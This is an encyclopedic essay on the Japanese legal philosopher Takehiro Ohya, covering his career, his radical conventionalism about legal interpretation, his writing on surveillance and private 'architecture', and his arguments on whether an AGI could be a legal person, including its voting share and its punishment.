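# Takehiro Ohya: career and work of a Japanese legal philosopher

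## Training, university posts and the turn to AI

Takehiro Ohya (大屋雄裕) is a Japanese legal philosopher and a professor in the Faculty of Law at Keio University in Tokyo. He taught at Nagoya University for fourteen and a half years before moving to Keio in 2015. Keio's staff register entry, *Ohya, Takehiro*, lists his main research fields as the philosophical basis of legal interpretation and the effect of information technology on legal and political systems. Since 2016 much of his work has dealt with artificial intelligence, and he has sat on several of the government committees that drafted Japan's guidelines for it.

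### What legal philosophy studies

Legal philosophy, or jurisprudence, is the study of what law, rights and legal interpretation are, and of what law ought to be. Speaking to a lay interviewer in 2024, in Keio University's *法哲学の視点で AIを考える* ("Thinking about AI from the viewpoint of legal philosophy"), Ohya contrasted it with scholarship on existing statutes, which covers constitutional, civil and commercial law. Scholars in those fields take the statutes Parliament has passed as given and argue about how to read them and apply them to actual cases. Their answers hold for one country at one time, and a court can overrule them. If most scholars favour one reading and the Supreme Court adopts another, the Court's reading is the correct one in Japan. Ohya concedes that a colleague from a science faculty might refuse to call this a search for truth.

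In Japan, the rest of legal studies is called basic legal science (基礎法学). Sociologists of law work in this field and can use statistics to find out whether an amendment had the effect its drafters wanted. Legal philosophers also work in it, but they mainly analyze concepts. They ask questions that start with *somosomo*, roughly "to begin with", such as what a right is or what a person is doing when interpreting a statute. Because they need not take existing law as given, they may also argue about which laws a society should have.

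His example is human rights. An ordinary right has an addressee, somebody who must perform the matching duty. A buyer's right to goods, for instance, matches the seller's duty to hand them over, and a buyer who has not paid cannot insist on delivery. The holder of an ordinary right can also give it up or transfer it. According to Ohya, human rights have no addressee, people have them without having to do anything first, and nobody can waive or transfer them. He thinks people who treat them as one more kind of right often reach an impasse in their reasoning, and he would rather not class them as rights at all.

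The example illustrates the method well, but its conclusion is open to dispute. In a sale, each side's right is the other side's duty, and each side must perform before it can claim. Many ordinary rights lack that second feature. A pedestrian's right not to be run over does not depend on having paid the driver. Whether a holder must be able to waive a right depends on what one thinks rights are for, which Ohya has debated at length with a colleague, the legal philosopher Kaoru Ando. Their 2017 book of debates opens with the gap between rights and human rights, and Ando's reply there discusses two rival theories. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty, so a right that nobody can waive is close to a contradiction, and Ohya's conclusion follows easily. On the interest theory, a right protects something that matters to the holder, so a right that cannot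 be waived poses no problem. Ohya's own essay in the book also considers human rights as duties of the state to act, which would give them an addressee after all.

Other specialists define the field slightly differently. Yonemura wrote *自己紹介* ("Introducing myself") for Rikkyo University after joining its staff in 2023. In it, he repeats the saying that a hundred legal philosophers have a hundred legal philosophies, and adds that they disagree even about what the field should be. He says it deals with the "big questions" about law in general, which no single provision or precedent can settle. Ohya would probably not object to that description.

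### Posts, a prize and learned societies

Ohya was interested in philosophy from high school and considered studying literature. In *Jurisprudence*, a Keio University research profile from November 2019, he recalled that he chose law because it let him look into social questions and offered better career prospects. He entered the University of Tokyo in April 1993, majored in public law and graduated in March 1997. As a student he met Tatsuo Inoue, who taught legal philosophy, and learned that some legal scholars did philosophy about society for a living. He also considered the civil service, but that would have meant giving up research and working on a narrow range of issues.

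From April 1997 to March 2001, Ohya was a research fellow (助手, *joshu*) in the University of Tokyo's graduate school of law and politics. Keio's register lists only one degree for him, an LL.B. from 1997. That would be unusual for a professor in many countries, but it is less so in Japanese law, where a few universities have long hired some of their best graduates straight into research posts. Sasaki (2012), in *東京帝国大学法学部助手に関する一考察*, studied the *joshu* post at Tokyo between 1926 and 1945 and found that the faculty used it to train independent scholars and then supplied them as teachers to the imperial universities around the country.

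A version of the route survives under the newer job title 助教 (*jokyō*). The University of Tokyo's *助教制度の改正について* (2023) allows the law faculty to hire about ten people a year at most, some of them directly from the undergraduate course. Those applicants normally need two-thirds of their grades in the top two bands and a recommendation from a future supervisor. They work under that supervisor for three years and must hand in a thesis at the end. Because they are staff and not doctoral students, they can only submit it for a doctorate later, as outside candidates, which the faculty has encouraged them to do since 2023. The Science Council of Japan's *法学研究者養成の危機打開の方策* (2011) lists this restriction as a drawback, since the council expected the doctorate to become the standard qualification for legal scholars.

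These accounts describe the post well before and well after Ohya held it, but his path fits the same pattern of a first degree, then a fellowship (four years in his case), then a thesis and a teaching job. His lack of a doctorate therefore reflects this route rather than interrupted training.

Nagoya University's *Takehiro OHYA*, a profile from his years there, lists the thesis as *Rule and Meaning: A Basic Theory on the Nature of Legal Interpretation*. The thesis deals with how legal texts get their meaning, and the Japan Association of Legal Philosophy gave him its encouragement prize for it in November 2005.

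Nagoya's Graduate School of Law hired him as an associate professor in April 2001. He lectured on the history of legal ideas, on information and law, and, in English, on the Japanese legal system. From April 2007 to March 2010 he held a second post in the university's Graduate School of International Development. Some of his papers from the Nagoya years concern Japan's efforts to help other countries build their legal systems. He advised the university's president from October 2010 to September 2015 and became a full professor in 2013. In October 2015 he took up his present chair at Keio.

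In 1997, the year he graduated, he joined the Japan Association of Legal Philosophy and the field's international body, the Internationale Vereinigung für Rechts- und Sozialphilosophie (IVR). In April 2017 he joined two societies closer to his later interests, the Japan Society for Law and Education and the Association of Law and Information Systems. He has been on the executive board of the Japan Association of Legal Philosophy since 2009. Keio's register lists no higher office there, but this is weak evidence that he has held none. The register's biographical text is identical to that in Digital Garage's *Takehiro Ohya*, a speaker biography for a 2018 conference, so Keio has probably not revised it for years.

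### From language to the internet to AI

Ohya began with the philosophy of language and the question of whether a legal text has a single correct interpretation. He calls this work "very theoretical and abstract". Inoue, by then his supervisor, advised him to find a more specific topic as well, one that would help him get a job and that he could explain to the general public. Ohya chose the internet, which was spreading fast in the 1990s, while few people were studying its effects on society. He told Keio University that he had chosen the subject for an "external" reason. Looking back, he sees a link between his two subjects, because law and the online world are both artificial structures created by other people's actions. He says he may have sensed this at the time.

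By 2004 he was writing on the fate of freedom in the information society, and in 2006 he wrote on flaming, or online pile-ons of abuse. His first book on surveillance followed in 2007. In this work he drew on the ideas of two American constitutional scholars, Lawrence Lessig and Cass Sunstein, and on the assumptions he thought they left unstated. *OHYA Takehiro*, his entry in the grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists him as a member of five projects that Inoue led between 2001 and 2018, the first on the public sphere and the later ones on legislation.

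The grants that Ohya led himself give the clearest record of how his subjects changed:

| Period | Project |
|---|---|
| April 2003 – March 2006 | Changes in public discourse through information technology, and legal values |
| April 2007 – March 2010 | Formation of the autonomous subject and changes in governance in the information society |
| April 2011 – March 2014 | Social control, from legal philosophy to a philosophy of order |
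| April 2014 – March 2019 | Reorganisation of the modern person and social order |
| April 2018 – March 2023 | Philosophical foundations of constitutional law |
| April 2024 – March 2028 | Development of AI technology and the transformation of the person |

AI appears in a title only in the last row of the table, but the person who makes his or her own decisions, and whom the law therefore holds responsible, is a subject of Ohya's work from 2007. He seems to have come to AI already asking what happens to a legal order that presupposes autonomous individuals when technology makes more and more of the decisions.

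In October 2016 Ohya spoke at Keio on "Privacy and Safety in the Age of AI", and that December he addressed Japan's society for futures studies on living alongside "machine intelligence". He was still interested in language, and two days before the December talk he had spoken on what Wittgenstein's philosophy could offer legal scholarship. In 2017 he followed the AI talks with papers on the rights of animals and AI and on the use of AI in courts.

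Ohya co-edited two collections published in 2020. He edited *AIと社会と法* ("AI, Society and Law") with Joji Shishido, Souichirou Kozuka and Ichiro Sato. Its subtitle is a question about whether a paradigm shift is coming. He was one of six editors of the second collection, *人工知能と人間・社会* ("Artificial Intelligence, Humans and Society"). In 2024, he gave the opening talk on "AI and law", the common theme of that year's meeting of the Japan Association of Legal Philosophy.

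His current grant, a modest 3.51 million yen over four years, began in the same year. According to the outline in KAKEN, the same national database, people can no longer make substantial decisions without help from AI, which raises the worry that others may manipulate them through it and makes it unclear who is responsible for the result. The usual model holds people responsible because they decided for themselves, and Ohya thinks it cannot resolve the question of responsibility. He proposes to develop two replacements, one in which individuals organise into groups that can resist, and another in which the law treats a person and the AI assisting them as a single unit. The second is more radical because it gives up the assumption that the human alone decides.

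Ohya has explained why a legal philosopher should do this work. In the 2019 profile, he said that his kind of research lets him think about technology that does not exist yet and may never exist. In the 2024 interview, he said that scholars of existing statutes need a statute to work on, and there was none for AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system able to solve varied, unknown problems beyond those its designers foresaw, had not arrived either; he mentioned 2040 or 2050 as dates for it. He argued that somebody therefore had to work out the concepts before there was any law or machine to apply them to. Keio University's video about his research, *いま、ここにないものの倫理 Ethics for the Unclear and Unpresent Danger*, takes its English title from "clear and present danger", an American judicial test for when the state may restrict speech. In the video, Ohya argues that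 law cannot keep up with technology, so people have to write rules for future risks and must draw their arguments from ethics.

This is persuasive for AGI but less so for the AI systems already in use, which fall under existing law on contracts, liability and personal data and give ordinary legal scholars plenty to interpret. Ohya remarked in 2019 that not many law scholars were working on the social impact of AI, yet a 2018 collection on robots, AI and law to which he contributed had more than a dozen other authors. Two of his co-editors on *AIと社会と法* specialize in existing law, Shishido in constitutional law and Kozuka in commercial law.

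## His books on legal interpretation, surveillance and freedom

Before he turned to AI, Ohya wrote about language and freedom. In 2006 he published 『法解釈の言語哲学』 ("The Philosophy of Language in Legal Interpretation"), on the same subject as his prize-winning fellowship thesis. Two books on freedom followed, 『自由とは何か』 ("What Is Liberty?") in 2007 and 『自由か、さもなくば幸福か?』 ("Give Me Liberty, or Give Me Happiness") in 2014. A book on the courts came out in 2018.

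### Whether a legal text has a fixed meaning

Ohya denies that a statute already has a meaning for judges to find, although judges usually write as if it did. The position he described to Keio University in 2019 is radical conventionalism, the view that people settle the meaning of a legal term by agreement each time they interpret it, and that earlier usage does not fix that meaning.

The subject goes back to a puzzle that the American philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that this does not fit her past usage. He suggests that by "plus" she always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5.

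The suggestion is absurd, but it is hard to name the fact that refutes it. All her past sums used smaller numbers, so they fit both functions. She may remember learning to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but then the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". She could also point out that she has always been disposed to answer 125, but a disposition only shows what she will say, not what she ought to say, and she is disposed to make some mistakes too. Kripke concluded from his reading of Wittgenstein that no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. There is only a community whose members give the same answers and stop crediting a person with addition if her answers differ too much from theirs.

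A simple legal rule raises the same problem. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. He thought that a car is plainly a vehicle, but that roller skates and toy cars are doubtful cases, where officials have to choose whether the rule applies. On his account, a legal word has a settled core of meaning, and judges have discretion only at its edges.

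Kripke's puzzle affects the core as well. If officials have turned away a hundred petrol cars and the first electric car then arrives at the gate, almost everyone would call it a vehicle. But a sceptic could propose that "vehicle" had always meant a conveyance that burns fuel, and all hundred earlier decisions would fit that proposal. A dictionary only supplies more words, each with its own finite history of use. The legislators' intentions do not help much either, since the legislators too had only words and some familiar examples in mind.

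For a radical conventionalist, the electric car counts as a vehicle once the people concerned treat it as one, and the same is true of the next petrol car. The claim about the petrol car makes the view radical, because a milder conventionalist would say that people agree on a meaning once and their convention then decides later cases. Ohya holds that no convention can do that, so people have to agree again in each case, even if they rarely notice. In 1959 the British philosopher Michael Dummett found a similar view of mathematics in Wittgenstein and called it "full-blooded conventionalism".

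Legal philosophers had long argued about how much freedom judges have. Shinichiro Hama's *ジョセフ・ラズの解釈多元論* ("Joseph Raz's interpretive pluralism") starts from the dispute between Hart and the American Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin rejected Hart's claim about discretion and argued that even a hard case normally has a right answer, which the judge finds by asking which reading shows the existing law in its best light. Raz allowed that a text may have several good interpretations. All three assumed that something in place before the judge decides limits the acceptable readings, and Ohya drops that assumption. The problem was also familiar in Japan. While Ohya was still a research fellow, Kosuke Nasu's *法の支配を支えるもの* ("What supports the rule of law", 1999) discussed the American critical legal scholars' doubts about whether law is determinate and what it means to follow a rule.

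An obvious objection is that nothing would then bind judges. If past usage does not fix what "vehicle" means, a judge who fines a man for pushing a pram through the park has made no mistake about the word. The man could not have known he was breaking the law, although one of the main reasons for writing laws down is to let people know what is forbidden.

Ohya's short statement for Keio University does not address this objection, but it suggests a reply. He says that people create meaning by agreement, which a judge cannot do alone. Other lawyers would find the pram ruling ridiculous and a higher court would probably reverse it, much as other people would correct someone who answered 5. The reply also fits Ohya's view that the Supreme Court's reading is the correct one in Japan. People can know the law in advance as long as they keep agreeing in practice. They mostly do, because they have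 similar training and lead similar lives, and Kripke's puzzle gives no reason to expect them to stop.

This deals with the eccentric judge, but it works less well if the whole court system goes wrong together. Suppose every court began to treat prams as vehicles and the public went along. On Ohya's view, prams would then be vehicles, and a critic would be wrong to say the courts had misread the statute. She could still call the rulings cruel or silly, but lawyers usually want to make a stronger complaint, that the judges had no authority to decide as they did. Ohya could reply that if Kripke is right, this complaint never had the basis people thought it had, so radical conventionalism takes nothing away from them.

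Much therefore depends on Kripke's argument, which many philosophers reject. They cite Wittgenstein's own remark that a person can grasp a rule without interpreting it. On this view, the woman who answers 125 is not choosing between theories about what she used to mean. The puzzle also applies to the agreement that is meant to solve it. The court and the public have agreed about only one case, the electric car, and a sceptic can ask what their agreement implies for the next. A radical conventionalist accepts that each agreement covers only its own case. But then nothing in an earlier ruling makes a later case like it, so it is unclear why courts should treat like cases alike.

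If other people's agreement restrains judges, the way courts are organised matters more than the wording of statutes. Ohya's 2018 book, 『裁判の原点』 ("Back to the Origin of Court Trial"), turns from the language of law to the courts. Its subtitle describes it as an introduction to legal studies that "moves society". In 2012 he had commented on Cass Sunstein's judicial minimalism, the idea that judges should decide no more than the case before them requires, in "Is There Any Need for the Judges to Go Further?" In March 2025 he wrote in the magazine *Chūō Kōron* about criminal trials and acquittals that people find hard to accept. He also wrote the textbook 『法哲学』 ("Philosophy of Law", 2014) with Hirohide Takikawa and Makoto Usami.

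### Architecture and the power of private firms

A town can also keep cars out of its park without any rule. Steel posts at the gate will stop a car whether or not the driver has read the sign, and nobody needs to decide what "vehicle" means. They will stop an ambulance too, which a judge would probably have let through. Lawrence Lessig calls this kind of control "architecture", meaning the design of a physical or digital environment that limits what people can do in it.

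In the final report on his 2014–2019 grant, Ohya placed Lessig's idea in a longer history. The American legal realists of the 1920s already saw law as one of several means of controlling behaviour, alongside social norms and markets, and scholars of law and economics take a similar view. Lessig added architecture to the list. He was mainly interested in computer networks, where a software company can control its users' behaviour through the code it writes. Ohya also applies the term to buildings and other physical surroundings.

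The idea matters for freedom because anyone who owns something can use architecture. The classical theory of constitutional rights concentrates on restraining the state, which it treats as the greatest danger to individual freedom. But while a statute has to be passed by a parliament, a firm that owns a bench or an app can add armrests so that nobody can lie down, or remove a button. Ohya calls such bodies, which stand between the state and the individual, intermediary organisations. The main examples used to be the churches, and today they are often large multinational companies. Voters did not choose these companies and cannot remove them. A dissatisfied user can leave, but that helps little if everyone she wants to talk to has stayed.

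*The Foumulation of Autonomous Subject and the Transformation of Governance Structure*, Ohya's summary of a project that began in 2007, criticised the habit of measuring liberty by the amount of state surveillance. A town without state cameras may be full of private ones, and a state that inspects a firm's records may protect the firm's customers. Ohya proposed to study the conflicts between the state, individuals and intermediary organisations instead.

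Ohya's emphasis on private power was less common in Japan than elsewhere. Tabata (2026) surveyed the literature on surveillance in *21世紀の監視社会論* ("Theories of the surveillance society in the 21st century") and found that Western critics often attack private technology firms, while most Japanese criticism targets public authorities. Tabata's long bibliography does not include Ohya's books.

In the 2007 book, whose subtitle refers to the disappearance of the "individual", Ohya argues that surveillance is moving from punishing misconduct afterwards to removing the opportunity beforehand. A shop can use its cameras to identify a thief after a theft, but if it connects them to face recognition, it can keep a known thief from entering. People often introduce preventive systems out of concern for others. The doors along a railway platform, for example, keep drunk passengers off the track, and few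 people object to them.

In Ohya's view, this kind of care can still damage autonomy, on which modern society depends. A legal prohibition is addressed to someone who can understand it and decide whether to obey. She may break it on principle and argue in court that it is unjust. If her car will not start after she has been drinking, she has nothing to decide, so she deserves neither credit for driving home sober nor blame for wanting to drive drunk. If an option disappears from a computer program, a user may never learn that it existed.

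The argument is strongest against control that is hidden or hard to challenge, and weaker against architecture in general. People have always lived with walls and locks, and a locked medicine cabinet does not stop a child from becoming an independent adult. Some restrictions even protect autonomy by keeping people alive, such as barriers that stop passengers from falling under trains. Whether a restriction is acceptable depends on how many options it removes, who removes them, and whether the people affected can find out and object. Ohya's attention to private owners helps address who removes the options, but his contrast between preventing conduct beforehand and responding to it afterwards does not show where the limit should lie.

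### Three possible societies

The 2014 book starts from a more pessimistic assumption. *Reinvestigating Social Control*, Ohya's summary of the project behind the book, states that modern government through law depends on people who decide for themselves. He thinks this arrangement had problems from the beginning and is now in decline. The book describes three kinds of society that might replace it.

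He calls the first a new medieval age and identifies it with neo-liberalism. In medieval Europe a person might answer to a king, a local lord, the church and a guild, each with its own rules and courts. The Australian scholar Hedley Bull used the comparison in 1977 to describe a world in which states share authority with other bodies. In today's version, large firms would take over much of the work of the church and the guild. People could gain some freedom by playing one power off against another, but how well they fared would depend on which organisations accepted them as members or customers.

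The second model is "government house" utilitarianism, in which an elite works out what will make people happiest and steers them towards it without telling them. Utilitarians judge actions and institutions by how much happiness they produce. The British philosopher Bernard Williams used the phrase critically, with the residences of colonial governors in mind. Architecture is an ideal tool for this kind of steering. People who do not know they are being steered will not feel coerced, and they may well be happier. Ohya takes the model seriously. In his 2019 grant report he called utilitarianism a leading rival, as a principle of government, to law based on autonomous individuals. Kaoru Ando, who defended utilitarianism as a theory of government in a 2007 book, is a natural opponent for Ohya here. The two debated a range of questions, including whether groups really exist, in 『法哲学と法哲学の対話』 ("A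 Dialogue between Legal Philosophies", 2017).

Milder forms of such steering already exist. A "nudge", as Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word, changes how a choice is presented without forbidding anything, for instance by enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Ohya wrote the commentary for the 2017 Japanese edition of Sunstein's *Choosing Not to Choose*, and in 2018 he published a paper on nudges and what lies beyond them. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to be public and easy to refuse, and these two conditions are most of what separates officials who nudge from the governors in Williams's criticism.

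The third model is the hyper-panopticon. The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham designed the original panopticon as a prison with a ring of cells around a watchtower. The guards can see into the cells, but the prisoners cannot see into the tower, so they must behave as if somebody were watching. Ohya's version has no privileged tower, and everyone, including the state, is watched equally by everyone else.

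Ohya supports the hyper-panopticon only conditionally. If people must give up the basic principles of modern society and choose among these three models, he argues, it is the only acceptable one, "however unpleasant". He bases this choice on justice, which he takes to require universal equality. In a new medieval age, a person's protection depends on the groups she belongs to. Under government house utilitarianism, the rulers hide knowledge from everyone else. Only the hyper-panopticon applies one rule to everyone. This standard resembles that of his teacher Tatsuo Inoue, for whom justice excludes distinctions that people could not defend if their positions were reversed.

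A reader can reject the conclusion by denying that modern principles must be abandoned, or by finding a fourth model. In his current grant project, Ohya is seeking new ways to assign responsibility, which suggests that he is still looking for a fourth model too.

### Whether unequal people can watch one another equally

Tabata mentions the science-fiction writer David Brin, whose *The Transparent Society* describes a similar world, where information about the powerful and the powerless alike is open to all. In a 2004 book, the American legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen called everyone watching everyone the "Omnipticon". Supporters of such openness expect it to make lying difficult, which should hurt people in power the most, since they have more to hide and others have more reason to look.

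But mutual watching is not enough for equality. East Germany had plenty of it. Tabata quotes an estimate of one secret policeman or informer for every 6.5 people, counting part-time informers. Their reports all went to the state, which did not report back. Ohya's model avoids this by putting the state under observation as well, so equality in his model depends heavily on whether citizens could really observe the state.

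A citizen with access to every camera in the country could still watch only a few at a time, while a large firm could have computers search all of them. Ohya himself told Keio University in 2019 that the speed and flow of information far exceed what one person can process. If this is a reason to doubt that individuals are autonomous, it is also a reason to doubt that they could keep watch over a ministry or a multinational.

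People also differ in what they can do with what they see. An employer can dismiss an employee after learning something embarrassing about him, while an employee who learns the same thing about the employer may only be able to gossip. The same exposure also harms some people more than others. Yamaguchi (2017), in *「監視社会」の限界と，射程の再設定* ("The limits of 'surveillance society' and a resetting of its range"), defines a surveillance society as one in which indiscriminate watching automatically determines whom society includes and excludes. Such surveillance may exclude a man with a criminal record even if the cameras record everyone in the same way.

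Even if equal exposure were possible, it would not guarantee freedom. The philosopher Byung-Chul Han, whom Tabata also discusses, argues that people in the information society feel free rather than watched, and that domination is complete once freedom and surveillance become one. People in a hyper-panopticon could all be too cautious to hold an unpopular opinion.

Ohya's best defence is that his argument compares the hyper-panopticon with two other models that have inequality built in. A new medieval age gives people different protections, and government house utilitarianism depends on secrecy. In a hyper-panopticon, inequality would be a failure by the society's own standard, so a citizen who found that a ministry had switched off its cameras would have a complaint the ministry could not dismiss. This is a real advantage, but to act on the complaint she would need auditors who could analyse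 the records and a court that could give the ministry orders. These belong to the modern legal order that the model is supposed to replace. The hyper-panopticon therefore works best as an addition to that order, although Ohya proposes it for a time when people have given that order up.

### American, Chinese and European answers

In 2019, Ohya compared how American, Chinese and European societies make up for the individual's limited capacity to handle information. In the American model, giant technology companies act on individuals' behalf and look after their well-being. In the Chinese model, the state does this, using advanced technology to exercise paternalistic power. Europeans give individuals strong legal rights so that they can keep control themselves.

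The list partly matches the one in the 2014 book. The American model leaves people in the care of powerful intermediary organisations, as in the new medieval age. The Chinese model partly resembles government house utilitarianism, although the Chinese state does not always hide what it does. The European model is an attempt to keep the modern principles that the 2014 book imagines people giving up. None of the three resembles the hyper-panopticon. These types are simplified, since American intelligence agencies also watch people, China has its own giant technology companies, and Europeans use American services every day.

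Ohya's premise poses the biggest problem for the European model. A right to refuse the use of one's data does little for someone who has no time to read the request, and most people who click "accept" on a website have not read what they are accepting. The American and Chinese models spare people that work, but people then have to trust a company or a government whose interests may differ from theirs. Ohya said in 2019 that he was working with AI researchers to define the specific problems and find out whether a Japanese model could solve them.

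## Whether an AI could be a legal person

In his books on freedom, Ohya worried about firms, states and software making choices for people. In the 2024 paper *AGI と社会と人類と* (*AGI, Society, and Human Being*), he asks whether the law might one day have to recognize software as a person. The paper imagines a society, perhaps around 2045, with AGI whose abilities are roughly as broad as a human's.

Legal personhood is the standing to hold rights and duties in law, which both human beings and bodies such as companies have. Ohya distinguishes between two Japanese words for "human", using *jinrui* (人類) for members of the species *Homo sapiens* and *ningen* (人間) for anyone whom society accepts as a member. This lets him ask whether an AGI might be *ningen* without being *jinrui*.

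### Reason, suffering and the machine

Much of the philosophy on this question grew out of debates about why humans have rights that dogs and other animals lack. If rights depend on reason or language, dogs have no claim to them, but neither does a patient who has permanently lost consciousness or a person with a very severe mental disability. If rights depend on the capacity to suffer, Ohya argues, such people keep their rights, but every animal with a sufficiently developed nervous system gains them too, and farming and eating meat would have to stop. The unconscious patient is also a hard case for this test, since she may feel no pain.

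Some people accept these results, including the American legal scholar Gary Francione, who wants all ownership and organised use of animals to end. White societies used the reason test to deny or restrict other peoples' rights, alleging that those peoples lacked reason.

An AGI would equal or surpass many people at reasoning and language, yet in Ohya's view it could not suffer. Under the reason test, it would therefore qualify as a person ahead of some human beings, while under the suffering test, a dog would qualify and the AGI would not. Neither test would include all humans and exclude both dogs and machines.

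Ohya assumes that machines cannot suffer. The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, in *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), agrees with him about existing robots, which he says are not self-conscious and do not suffer. But Pagallo also accepts the American Lawrence Solum's 1992 point that conceptual argument alone cannot rule out AI personhood. Ohya's assumption is less certain for the AGI of 2045, which engineers may build very differently.

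### An estate with nobody in it

Ohya thinks debates about AI personhood get confused because people mix two kinds of reason for granting it. Society owes a being essential personhood because of what it is, whatever the consequences. If dogs qualify because they feel pain, people must respect their rights even if that makes it harder for some humans to survive. Instrumental personhood is granted because it is useful, regardless of what the thing is like inside. For example, business partners can trade together without forming a company, but the law lets them create one because a company is more stable and can grow more easily.

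His most extreme example is an estate with no known heir, which Article 951 of the Japanese Civil Code covers. Suppose a man dies leaving a car and some furniture, and nobody knows whether he has any relatives. If his things had no owner, the first person to take the car could keep it, and a daughter who turned up a month later would have to try to get it back. Article 951 avoids this by automatically making the estate a legal person, with an administrator to manage it. If the daughter appears, the law treats that legal person as never having existed, and she inherits from the moment of her father's death. If no heir appears, the administrator pays the creditors, somebody who nursed the man may receive a share, and the state takes the rest.

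A company has people whose thoughts and actions the law can attribute to it, but the estate consists only of property, so a legal person evidently does not need an inner life. A legislature could therefore make today's AI systems legal persons if it saw some advantage in doing so. Ohya thinks the hard question for AGI is about essential personhood.

Ohya tests the distinction on a European proposal. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a draft for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Delvaux (2016) asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", with duties that included paying for damage they caused. Ohya reads this as mainly instrumental, and the text supports his reading. The electronic person is the last of six options for handling liability, after others including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register.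 The draft also calls robots' autonomy "purely technological". One recital does raise the question of what robots are by nature, as Ohya acknowledges. He is less accurate in listing tax among the reasons for the status, since Delvaux covers tax separately, in a paragraph on what companies should report.

The full European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, according to its *Civil law rules on robotics*. By then the wording offered electronic personhood only for "the long run". The EU has since moved away from the idea. Pizzetti writes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the EU now treats even the most advanced AI systems as products.

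Ohya's other test case is Pagallo's 2013 book, which compared robots with Roman slaves. Ohya classes the comparison under essential personhood, on the ground that Pagallo places robots by nature somewhere between animals and people. This looks like a mistake, because Pagallo's reasoning is as practical as the reasoning behind the estate. As he explains in his 2018 article, Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet they were accountable to some degree in business. The head of a household could give a slave a sum of money or property, the *peculium*. Pagallo suggests that robots might have a digital peculium from which victims could claim compensation. His stated concern is efficient commerce, not the dignity of robots. His proposal does not create a legal person, and he rejects full personhood for robots in the foreseeable future. Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* also treats the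 digital peculium as an alternative to electronic personhood.

If instrumental personhood is justified by its usefulness, harmful consequences count against it. Pagallo discusses a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who fear that owners would use robots to avoid liability, leaving victims with nobody to sue once a robot's account was empty. Pagallo thinks registers and insurance could deal with this. But one of Delvaux's options would have let manufacturers and owners limit their liability for property damage to whatever was in the robot's fund, which is close to what the three critics feared.

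Rights can also spread from one kind of person to the other. Legislatures created companies for convenience, but as Pagallo points out, American companies now have freedom of speech, which most European companies lack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects the United States to eventually recognise some form of AI personhood, because lawyers argue by analogy from existing cases. Ohya's distinction can help show that such an analogy is weak, but courts may still draw the analogy.

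### Whether groups are real

Lawyers have long argued about whether a company is a real thing or a convenient fiction. Ohya and Kaoru Ando took up the question in "Groups, and Only Groups", a chapter of their 2017 book of debates. Ando argues that groups exist and cannot be reduced to their members, and even that an individual human being is a group. Ohya defends the older view that a group's personhood is a fiction.

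Ando and Ohya are closer than this suggests. In a handout from February 2016, Ohya noted that both deny any deep difference in kind between human and corporate persons. Ando holds that human beings are real in the way that groups are, while Ohya holds that the law sets up legal personhood in either case for reasons of policy. Ohya immediately applied this to AI, arguing that if policy decides who is a legal person, it can decide about machines too.

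The civil-law scholar Taro Suizu, commenting on the debate, saw little point in the question. In a passage that Ohya quotes in 2024, Suizu says that the law would have nothing to deal with if no social reality lay behind a company, and that the company's legal personality obviously comes from the law. On this view, each theory describes one side of the same thing. This is sensible for companies but fits the estate less well, since the estate's social reality is just some property and a few people who might have claims on it.

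The handout also raises a difficulty for the 2024 paper. If all legal personhood is a matter of policy, it is unclear how there can also be an essential personhood that society owes whatever the consequences. The two ideas are compatible if essential personhood is a moral reason for adopting a policy. A dog or an AGI has no rights in court until parliament passes a law, but parliament may have a duty to pass that law.

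### One vote or 200 million

Ohya sees two difficulties if society recognises an AGI as a holder of human rights because of what it is. One is that the AGI may not be an individual.

Human beings are separate because they cannot feel one another's pain. A woman feels the pain in her own toe but has to infer her brother's from his bruise, his face or his shout. Ohya suggests that people developed language and habits of consideration because of this separation. Networked machines may not be separate in this way. A car's navigation system already sends the car's speed and wiper movements to a server that tracks traffic and rain. If a future network steered every car to produce the best result for society as a whole, it would be hard to say whether each device was an individual or only a terminal of one large individual. Ohya favours saying either that the devices are terminals or that such a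 system contains no individuals. He compares it to *Solaris*, Stanisław Lem's novel about humans who confront a single planet-wide intelligence.

Whether an AGI counts as one person or many matters for voting. In an invented example, a country has 100 million human voters and one AGI that runs on 200 million terminals. If the whole system gets one vote, it is one voter in 100,000,001. If every terminal gets a vote, the AGI casts 200 million of the 300 million votes, all for the same side, and wins even if every human votes against it. Ohya finds both results unacceptable and asks whether any arrangement in between is possible.

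A parliament could give an AGI, say, 10 million votes, but nobody could explain why that was the right number. With 100 million human voters, the AGI would decide any two-way contest in which the larger human side had fewer than 55 million votes. If people split 54 million to 46 million, it could join the minority and win by 56 million to 54 million.

Ohya objects that one vote would give the AGI too little influence for its political rights to mean anything. But one vote is not obviously unfair. Every human voter in the example has the same share, so if the system really is one individual, it is treated like any other. Democracies gave up the kind of argument that would give it more votes because of its size. Ohya himself recalls in the 2017 book that Britain once allowed large landowners several votes, before electorates moved to one each.

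His picture also depends on how engineers build AGI. Two copies of a present-day chatbot do not automatically share information between their conversations. This makes them more separate than Ohya's networked cars, and each might have a better claim to be an individual. They would still tend to vote alike because they had the same training, and a company could add voters by starting more copies.

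### Punishing something that cannot be hurt

The other difficulty is vulnerability, the capacity to be hurt and to die. Human beings are born helpless, depend on others, grow old and die, whereas an AGI would die only if somebody designed it to. Ohya argues that criminal law depends on vulnerability in two ways. The law forbids violence because people can be hurt, and it enforces the ban by taking away part or all of the offender's limited life. He cites Jeremy Bentham, who saw punishment as artificial pain that prevents the pain of crime. A ten-year sentence takes an eighth of an eighty-year life but takes nothing comparable from a machine that can run indefinitely.

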